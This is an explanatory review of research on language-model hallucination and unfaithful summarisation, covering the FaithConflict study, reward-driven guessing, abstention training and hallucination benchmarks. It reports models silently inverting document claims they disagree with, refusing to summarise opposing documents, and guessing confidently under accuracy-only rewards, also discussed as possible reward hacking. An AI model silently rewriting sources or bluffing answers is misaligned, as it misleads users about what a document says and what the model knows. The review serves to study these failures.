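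The difference between the two models may come from the sources they cited rather than from how carefully they read them. Fan and colleagues note that GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models could not open directly from search results. In some failures, a model may therefore have guessed at the contents of a paper it had seen only in part. This is still a fault, because the model could have made a more limited claim, but it differs from misreporting a text that was in the prompt.

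The judge is also imperfect. Two postgraduate students each spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0 per cent of the reference checks but only 87.9 per cent of the content checks. The students agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent of the content checks, so some of these were hard for people too. Errors on this scale could not explain Opus 4.5's improvement with search, but they make small differences between models uncertain.

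Hallucination became more common in later turns on the subjects that required citations. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later. The model's input is the whole conversation, including its own mistakes, and staying consistent with that text means repeating them. In programming, errors became less common, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

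### FaithConflict: the same document with a different claim

*HalluHard* counts unsupported claims regardless of cause. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied one possible cause, the model's disagreement with the document. They argue that training models to be safe and helpful teaches them to change claims they object to, often without telling the reader, and they call this alignment-induced unfaithfulness.

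Their dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair are worded identically except for the central claim. The "confirming" version makes a claim that models generally accept, such as that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death. In this example, the "opposing" version says they should sleep on their stomachs. Each document averages 264 words and presents the claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions, so that nothing else in the text gives the model a reason to doubt it.

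The pairs fall into three groups. The safety group has 386 pairs, about health, scientific misinformation and social prejudice. The capability group has 248, about mathematics and plain facts, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth. The remaining 306, labeled subjective, cover politics, history and open scientific questions. The model receives a document and an instruction to summarize it in one sentence.

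Another language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, assigns each summary one of eight labels. Here is how six of them would apply if a document reported that a study had "confirmed" 1899 as the opening date of the Eiffel Tower:

| Summary | Label | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| "A study confirmed that the tower opened in 1899." | Faithful | Yes |
| "A study confirmed that the tower opened in 1899. [Note: other sources give 1889.]" | Transparent disclaimer | Yes |
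| "A study claims that the tower opened in 1899." | Hedging | No |
| "A study falsely concluded that the tower opened in 1899." | Editorial labelling | No |
| "A study confirmed that the tower opened in 1899. However, it opened in 1889." | Appended correction | No |
| "A study confirmed that the tower opened in 1889." | Silent inversion | No |

The other two labels, both unfaithful, are for refusing to summarize the document and for treating it as fiction or satire. The main measure is the difference in faithfulness between the two versions:

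$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate(confirming)} - \text{FaithRate(opposing)}$$

A gap of zero means the model reports claims equally faithfully whether or not it agrees with them. Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 models, counting different training stages of the same model separately, and found a positive gap in every one. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Confirming (%) | Opposing (%) | FaithGap (points) |
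|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B, SFT without safety data | 94.5 | 90.7 | 3.8 |
| Tulu-3 70B, after SFT | 97.1 | 92.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 97.1 | 89.9 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 83.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 78.6 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 95.7 | 69.6 | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B, after DPO | 96.7 | 65.5 | 31.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B, after reinforcement learning | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 66.7 | 32.3 |

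The models could do the task, since they summarized nearly all the confirming documents faithfully. Tulu's developers released the model after each training stage, which makes it possible to see when the gap grew. It was small after supervised fine-tuning, grew to more than seven times that size after DPO, and hardly changed in the final stage.

The type of failure changed too. In the safety group, Tulu-3 70B silently inverted 6.2 per cent of the opposing claims after SFT and 46.9 per cent after DPO. If a user asked this model to summarize a leaflet with dangerous advice about infant sleep, its summary might well attribute the correct advice to the leaflet.

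Zahraei and colleagues distinguish silent inversion from hallucination, which they define as inventing content absent from the source. By the older definition, silent inversion is clearly intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source. They add evidence that such contradictions can follow a pattern that tests with ordinary, accurate documents would miss.

They also conclude that larger and more capable models are less faithful to claims they reject. The Llama results fit this, but the evidence is mixed. Among the Tulu models after SFT, the 70B version had a smaller gap than the 8B version (4.2 points versus 6.3). After DPO, the 8B version had a gap of 26.1 points, larger than those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. How a model was trained seems to matter at least as much as its size.

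### What the FaithGap leaves out

The FaithGap counts refusals and silent inversions alike. Claude Sonnet had the largest gap, but in the safety group it refused to summarize 46.6 per cent of the opposing documents and silently inverted only 1.3 per cent. A refusal may be unhelpful, but it doesn't mislead the reader about what the document says. Claude was among the safest models to rely on by rate of silent inversion, and Tulu-3 70B was among the worst.

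A disclaimer is also hard to distinguish from an appended correction. Both include the claim and a warning that it may be wrong, but only a clearly separated note counts as faithful. The answer "The document gives 1899, but the tower opened in 1889" would probably count as an appended correction, even though it contains everything the reader needs. The instruction to write one sentence adds to the problem by leaving little room for a separate note.

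The gap also doesn't show how faithful a model is overall. When Zahraei and colleagues told Claude to reason step by step before summarizing, its gap stayed almost the same, at 32.1 points, but its faithfulness fell to 42.4 per cent for confirming documents and 10.3 per cent for opposing ones. Claude often described the documents as parody or a thought experiment. The scoring counts this as a failure, though there was some reason to doubt the documents, which were made from templates and described studies that never took place.

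Results were milder on real documents. Seven models summarised 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When the models answered directly, between 37.2 and 45.7 per cent of the summaries were unfaithful, usually because they hedged. Only 2 of 4,592 responses, including those with step-by-step reasoning, were silent inversions. Hedging by writing that a Reddit post "claims" something may just be careful reporting. The high rates of silent inversion may therefore depend on the unusual combination of a formal research report and a confident statement that the model strongly rejects.

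Using a model as the judge seems to be a smaller problem. Five people judged whether 100 of the same summaries were faithful, and their majority verdict matched the model's every time. An error rate of 2 or 3 per cent could still go undetected in a sample of 100. An error that size would matter for a gap of 3.8 points but not for one of 31.

### Whether safety training causes the gap

The growth during DPO could come from safety examples in the training data or from another aspect of preference learning. Zahraei and colleagues tested this by training two versions of Llama-3.1 8B with the Tulu 3 data and method. One version used all the data. For the other, they used a language model to identify examples in which the assistant refused, warned or moralised, removed those examples, and repeated some of the rest to keep the amount of data the same.

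| Training | FaithGap with safety data | FaithGap without |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 21.8 | 20.2 |

The filtering worked in that it lowered the final model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4, but more than nine tenths of the gap remained. Removing the data improved faithfulness by 7.5 points after DPO in the safety group and slightly reduced it in the capability group. The researchers conclude that safety training is a primary cause of unfaithfulness on safety-related subjects, and that a model's own knowledge explains most of the rest.

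The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that safety data contributed to the problem, but most of the overall gap came from other parts of the training. The results for mathematics and plain facts also support this. Averaged over all 22 models, the gap was 30.7 points in the safety group, 16.8 in the capability group and close to zero in the subjective group. Safety training doesn't target wrong integrals, so the 16.8 points probably reflect an ordinary conflict between the supplied text and what the models learned in training.

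Preference data could strengthen a model's reliance on its own knowledge even if it contains no safety examples. A judge comparing two summaries of the faulty history may favour the one that says 1889 because it looks correct. Zahraei and colleagues propose that preference pairs often treat faithful summaries of objectionable documents as the worse response, but their evidence is incomplete. When both responses came from fixed templates, the Tulu project's reward model preferred the faithful one in 78.6 per cent of safety pairs and 97.4 per cent of subjective pairs. When models had written the responses, it showed no significant preference on safety subjects.

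When the researchers repeated the DPO stage for Tulu-3 8B with pairs in which the faithful summary was the preferred response, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is good evidence that developers can train for faithfulness directly, though it does not show that the original pairs trained the model to be unfaithful.

Instructing models to report only what the document states, without adding knowledge or opinion, had uneven effects. Faithfulness to opposing documents rose from 78.6 to 96.1 per cent for GPT-4o and from 83.2 to 97.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. These two models may have interpreted the original request as asking them to inform the reader about the subject. Claude improved only from 66.7 to 75.5 per cent, and four of the fifteen models tested got worse. One of the four, Gemma-3 12B, had often reported prejudiced claims with a separate disclaimer. The new instruction ruled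 out disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on prejudiced claims fell from 86.9 to 60.6 per cent.

Ambiguity in the request cannot explain the whole gap. In another test, the models had to say whether the document supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, "based only on what the document states". The average gap for the 19 open models was still 33.0 points in the safety group, and saying that a document contradicts its own conclusion is an error however the request is read.

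*Emergent Unfaithfulness* is a preprint, and its main results come from single responses about one type of artificial document. It provides strong evidence that models are less faithful when they report claims they reject, and good evidence that the problem grows during preference training. The evidence that safety training is the main cause is much weaker.

### Whether a model should repeat a dangerous falsehood

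A parent might give a model the leaflet that tells people to put infants to sleep on their stomachs and ask for a summary. The case for repeating the advice without comment is that the parent asked for the leaflet's contents. Many people need an exact report of claims that may be false. A fact-checker has to know what a post claims, and a doctor needs a patient's symptoms as the patient described them, even if they seem unlikely. Comments on every doubtful claim would get in the way of this work. The model's comments may also be wrong, and a person who wanted them could ask.

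The case against is that the parent may follow the advice. A summary often replaces the document, so the reader may never see details that would have made them suspicious, and a fluent summary can make a poor source seem more reliable. The model has information that could prevent serious harm, and the parent might not know to ask for it. Attributing the advice to the leaflet keeps the summary from being false, but the summary could still mislead the parent.

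Zahraei and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by separating requests to report a source from requests for advice. They accept that a model should intervene if someone asks whether to drink bleach, but hold that it should not secretly rewrite a document it was asked to report. This distinction is hard to apply to the parent's request, because people often ask for a summary so they can decide what to do.

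An open disclaimer meets most of the concerns on both sides. The model reports the leaflet's advice and adds, separately, that medical guidance recommends the opposite. A silent change might protect the parent equally well in this case, but it does so by giving a false account of the leaflet. The parent would have no reason to distrust the leaflet's other advice or to warn anyone else about it. The difference matters even more when the model is mistaken:

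| Response | The document is wrong | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the claim without comment | The reader may believe a falsehood | The reader gets the truth |
| Change the claim silently | The reader gets the truth but misjudges the source | The reader gets a falsehood and believes the source said it |
| Repeat the claim with a disclaimer | The reader sees the claim and the correction | The reader sees the true claim and a mistaken doubt |

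If a model silently changes what a document says instead of adding a disclaimer, the reader doesn't see both versions and doesn't know there is anything to check. This matters especially for new findings and recent events, where the document is more likely than the model to be up to date.

Readers may learn to ignore disclaimers if a model adds them to claims that are merely surprising. Software that extracts facts from thousands of documents may discard a disclaimer or store it as part of the claim, so such systems need a separate field for disclaimers. A user who knows that a document is false can reasonably ask for a summary without one. But when an ordinary reader would see a dangerous claim, an extra sentence is worth adding to keep the summary accurate and the reader safe.

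## 2025 to 2026: why models guess, and how scoring could change it

A model with no document to consult can still avoid a false answer by responding "I don't know." In 2025, several results suggested that training models to reason made them less likely to give that response.

### Models that answered more and erred more

OpenAI (2025) reported one such result in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a document on the models' abilities and risks. Both are reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, like their predecessor o1. OpenAI tested all three on short factual questions from SimpleQA and from PersonQA, a set about people. The figures are percentages.

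| Test | Result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| SimpleQA | Hallucinated | 44 | 51 | 79 |
| PersonQA | Correct | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| PersonQA | Hallucinated | 16 | 33 | 48 |

On PersonQA, o3 gave more right answers than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. If both results are shares of all questions, which fits the SimpleQA totals, o1 left 37 per cent of PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 left 8 per cent. On that reading, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. OpenAI similarly said that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more accurate and more inaccurate ones. The company expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less, but said that explaining the results would take more research.

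The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the finding deserved its many headlines, because PersonQA is OpenAI's internal test and the company had apparently shared no further details of it. On SimpleQA, which is public, the difference between o1 and o3 was much smaller. The comparison also can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference, since o1 had gone through it too.

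Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested that step. They trained four small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and measured how often each model declined unanswerable questions before and after training. The rate fell for every model on all three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30 per cent of the unanswerable word problems in one test before training and 8 per cent afterwards. The reward could explain the drop, because a right answer earned 1 and anything else, whether a wrong answer or "I don't know", earned 0.

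In one of their problems, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. If the list starts at 1, the erased number must be 7. Without that condition, many answers are possible, but a model trained in the ordinary way assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi, Zhao and Song then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. They had used another model, o3-mini, to write these by altering real problems, and about 87 per cent of those checked by hand were good. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90 to 85 per cent on school mathematics and from 57 to 50 per cent on a competition, but stayed at 72 per cent on a third test. The smallest model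 hardly changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30 per cent.

Although the same model was trained only on mathematics, it also declined 99 per cent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9 per cent. Shi, Zhao and Song concluded that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. That is possible, but all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that declined almost every factual question, including ones it could answer, would have scored just as well.

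### Why next-word prediction leaves errors behind

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang proposed a more general explanation of why models guess, first in a 2025 preprint and then in *Nature*. Three of the four have worked at OpenAI. The preprint, *Why language models hallucinate*, describes a model that was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

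In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining produces factual errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They show that a model that generates only valid text could also be used to tell valid text from errors, so if telling them apart is hard, avoiding errors must be hard too. *TruthfulQA* describes a different source of error, in which models repeat falsehoods from their training text.

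Their proof uses the following symbols:

- $V$ is the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of texts in each.
- $p$ is the distribution of the training text, which contains no errors.
- $\hat p$ is the trained model, so $\hat p(x)$ is the probability that it generates text $x$.
- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.

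They then define a classification test called "Is it valid?". Half of its examples come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random from $E$. The model becomes a classifier by a simple rule: call a text valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, and an error otherwise. The share of examples that this classifier gets wrong is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. The result is

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

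The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term is $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of texts the classifier labels valid. It is the difference between how often texts in $T$ appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text.

Suppose a model has to complete "Her birthday is" for someone who never appears in its training text. One of the 365 dates is valid and the other 364 are errors, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. The label is correct for the 364 errors but wrong for the true birthday, which makes up half of the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is in $T$, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, and the model's actual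 rate of 364/365 is almost the same.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier labels an error as valid, the model must give that error a probability above $1/|E|$, while the error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. Errors mislabeled this way therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

The classifier can also call a valid text an error when the model gives it too little probability. Suppose such texts make up 30 per cent of the training distribution. If $\delta$ is 0, the model generates texts from below the threshold 30 per cent of the time. There are only $|V|$ valid texts, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so nearly all of that 30 per cent must be errors.

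Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model gave too much probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling their probabilities down slightly would improve its score for predicting the training text. When no small rescaling of this kind would improve the score, $\delta$ is 0.

A model can satisfy the bound without making things up. If the training text usually gives an answer, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything has a large $\delta$, so the bound allows it to make no errors. Kalai and colleagues call a small $\delta$ a weak form of calibration and accept that a well-aligned model should be badly calibrated in this sense. Because $\delta$ compares the model only with its training text, a model with a large $\delta$ can still be calibrated in the usual sense, meaning that it reports its confidence accurately.

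### Facts that appear only once

Some classification problems are easy. Correct spelling follows patterns, so a good model seldom misspells a word. Birthdays have no pattern, and knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

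Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\mathrm{sr}$, the singleton rate, is the share of them that contain a fact found nowhere else in the training data. $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to a question $c$, so $|E_c|$ is 364 for a birthday. If 20 per cent of 100 million birthday examples are singletons and $\delta$ is 0, the two correction terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A pretrained model will then give a false birthday at least 18 per cent of the time. For capital cities, which appear often in training text, the singleton rate and the bound are both close to zero.

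Facts seen only once matter, even though a model can memorise them, because their number indicates how many facts the model has never seen. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records ten birds, and eight belong to two common species while the other two are each the only one of their kind, there are probably more species nearby that the birdwatcher hasn't seen. Turing's method estimates the chance that the next bird is a new species as the share of birds that were the only one of their kind, which is 2 in 10.

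The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an ideal learner that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, so its errors come from unseen facts. When asked about one of these, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much improved.

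The theory explains wrong birthdays better than invented references. Researchers publicise their work, so most papers appear many times in training text, and the singleton rate should be low. Yet models have often invented references, and *HalluHard* found that even models from late 2025 did so. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. They similarly attribute errors in counting a word's letters to models processing tokens rather than letters. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

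### Why accuracy scores reward a guess

Later training stages could remove many of these errors by teaching a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to do this because they compare models mainly by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure that a church opened in 1874. Guessing earns it 0.6 points on average, compared with 0 for "I don't know". Guessing would still score better on average if the model were only 1 per cent sure.

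A penalty for errors changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points and abstaining earns 0, a guess made with confidence $c$ earns $c - (1-c)L$ on average. Guessing therefore scores better than abstaining only if $c$ is above $L/(1+L)$.

| Penalty per error | Answer only if confidence is above | Average score for a guess at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
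| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Penalising wrong answers can reverse the ranking of real models. On PersonQA, o3 scores 59 and o1 scores 47 without a penalty, but if each error loses a point, o3 scores 26 and o1 scores 31. Kalai and colleagues give a clearer case from SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent of the questions correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and did not answer the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. It ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

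They also examined ten influential benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark chat responses out of 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with some factual errors, so "I don't know" could score below a response containing a hallucination.

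Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help while most prominent tests reward guessing, so they would rather change the prominent ones. They propose penalizing wrong answers, as some human exams have long done, and also stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A question might end with a note that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. The model can then guess freely when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high, as a student would.

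### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would change which methods look worthwhile. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They then added a simple method for reducing hallucination. Each model answered twice, gave its first answer if it judged that the two agreed, and otherwise abstained.

The table shows average scores without and then with this check. "Closed" means that the question didn't mention the scoring.

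| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty of 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. The share of wrong answers is the first column minus the second, and for GPT-5 it fell from 44 to 14 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that removed two thirds of GPT-5's false statements. The check raised every score with open rubrics.

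The improvement without a penalty needs careful interpretation because the researchers used a different check there. Abstaining could earn nothing, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The second column also shows that a penalty favoured the check even when the researchers didn't mention the penalty in the questions, so the penalty alone is enough to make the method look worthwhile.

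Stating the penalty also helped without any check. It raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so these models could abstain to some extent when told the penalty. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models still answered too often without the check and scored below zero, worse than a program that always abstained.

Open rubrics also made it possible to ask for guesses. When the instructions told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent, above o4-mini's 20.2. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate in the ordinary test because it was more cautious, not because it knew less.

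The experiment did not involve training any models. It shows which method a developer who chooses by score would prefer, but not that developers would build more reliable models if benchmarks changed. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state how serious an error would be for them. A model that responds well to a stated penalty may still misjudge the stakes when a user asks about a drug dose without stating one.

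### Whether incentives are the cause

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the whole explanation, arguing that a language model can't choose between guessing and withholding an answer because it only generates likely text. On this view, rewards change the style of the text, but hallucination results from how the model works.

The objection is a useful warning against reading too much into "I don't know". A model also produces those words by predicting tokens, and they may not reflect any search of its knowledge. But even if abstaining is only a change of style, it prevents many false statements, such as wrong dates. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63 per cent of SimpleQA questions, and the four models in the experiment nearly always abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

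OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short summary of the preprint, similarly argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. It also argues that greater accuracy won't solve the problem, because some questions have no available answer, no matter how large the model is or how well it searches.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position between these two. It holds that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that scoring adds more when it rewards guesses. The guarantee can apply only to a model that keeps answering. Neither theory settles the practical question of how many right answers a developer must give up for each wrong one avoided.

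*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a narrower criticism that is harder to answer. It notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response to each is different. Until such experiments give clear results, it remains uncertain how much hallucination in finished models comes from scoring.

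### Training with a reward for abstaining

If scoring affects how often a model guesses, changing the reward in training should change it too. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a three-way reward that gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared this with a two-way reward that gave −1 for abstaining as well as for a wrong answer.

Both versions used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and favours those that did better than the group's average. For an answer with reward $r_i$, the size of this push, called the advantage, is

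$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a model answers four times, abstaining once and giving three wrong dates. With the two-way reward, all four answers score −1, so training favours none of them. With the three-way reward, the abstention scores 0 and each wrong date scores −1. The mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the abstention has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong date has −0.58. If the group instead held two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the mean would be 0.25 and the abstention would score below it. An abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50 per cent threshold for a penalty of 1.

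Wei and colleagues tested the models on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. These are average percentages for Llama 3.1 8B. "Examples of abstaining" means supervised fine-tuning in which "I don't know" replaced the answer to any question the model had got wrong in all 256 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues tried a similar remedy.

| Training | Documents | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
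|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Examples of abstaining | No | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Two-way reward | No | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-way reward | No | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| None | Yes | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Examples of abstaining | Yes | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Two-way reward | Yes | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-way reward | Yes | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention. Without documents, it turned the abstentions into about 5 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones per 100 questions, much like the change from o1 to o3 on PersonQA. The three-way reward cut wrong answers from 53.1 to 20.5 per cent while losing only about one right answer in 100. The examples of abstaining removed fewer wrong answers and lost far more right ones.

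This is good evidence that the reward affects guessing, because the two versions differed only in how they scored an abstention. With documents, the two-way model would rank higher on an ordinary accuracy leaderboard because it answered 7.8 more questions per 100 correctly, even though it gave more than twice as many false answers. The models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models that know more may face a different trade-off.

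### Training with a reward for honest confidence

An abstention hides whatever the model did know. A user who is dating a church might prefer "probably 1874, but I'm only 60 per cent sure". In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues train a model to give both an answer $y$ and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the reward is

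$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. Suppose an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A model that reports $q = 1$ scores 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, an average of 0.2. A model that reports $q = 0.6$ scores 0.84 if right and −0.36 if wrong, an average of 0.36, and no other value of $q$ does better. If an answer has probability $c$ of being right, the best possible average is $c^2$. This rises with $c$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

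Some measures of calibration would not work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, could encourage a model to be wrong on purpose. With that penalty, an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right averages about −0.07 at best, while a deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. With the Brier score, the absurd answer still earns 0, but the honest attempt averages 0.36.

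Even a perfectly calibrated model can give many false answers, so the method helps only if users consider the model's confidence, or if software withholds answers when that confidence is below a threshold suited to the task.

### How often current models are wrong without search

A test of what a model knows, and whether it recognises what it doesn't, has to be closed-book, with no search or documents. The company Artificial Analysis launched one, *AA-Omniscience*, in November 2025. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and the overall score runs from −100 to 100.

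At launch, all but three of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and even the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above 0. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was less than a third of GPT-5's. All these developers faced the same public leaderboards, so they evidently have some freedom to train a model that abstains, even when leaderboards score accuracy.

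By September 2026, the top score had risen to 44, for GPT-6 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so results from the two editions aren't comparable. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed these leaders:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
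| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain such scores. The company publishes a tenth of the questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

The best models therefore still fail to answer about a third of these questions correctly, and they differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68 and net score of 46 imply that it answered about 22 per cent of all questions wrongly. Carbon's figures imply about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong, so Fable 5.1 gave over four times as many wrong answers as Carbon, although it also answered more questions correctly.

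### What the hallucination rate leaves out

In AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate isn't the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. It is the share answered wrongly among those it didn't answer correctly:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

For Fable 5.1 that is about 22 out of 32, or 69 per cent. The formula measures how often a model answers when it should have abstained. That is reasonable to measure, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know how often the model is wrong. Here are results per 100 questions for three made-up models.

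| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny and cautious | 2 | 1 | 97 | 1% | 1 |
| Large | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 40 |
| Larger | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 70 |

The tiny model has the lowest hallucination rate because it hardly answers anything. The larger model makes the same number of errors as the large one and gives 30 more right answers, yet its hallucination rate is two and a half times as high. The September edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* had a case similar to the first row. It listed MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, at 1 per cent.

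The term also means different things in different documents. OpenAI's system card seems to count hallucinations as a share of all questions, which gives PersonQA rates of 16 per cent for o1 and 33 per cent for o3. The AA-Omniscience formula would give about 30 and 80 per cent for the same answers.

News reports often drop these details. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), published on 13 November, reported that AA-Omniscience v1.1 had recorded this figure for an unreleased Google model on 7 November. The benchmark's own page had given Carbon 11 per cent six days earlier, and the 4 per cent figure was for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's rate could have changed in between, but Voss more likely confused the two models.

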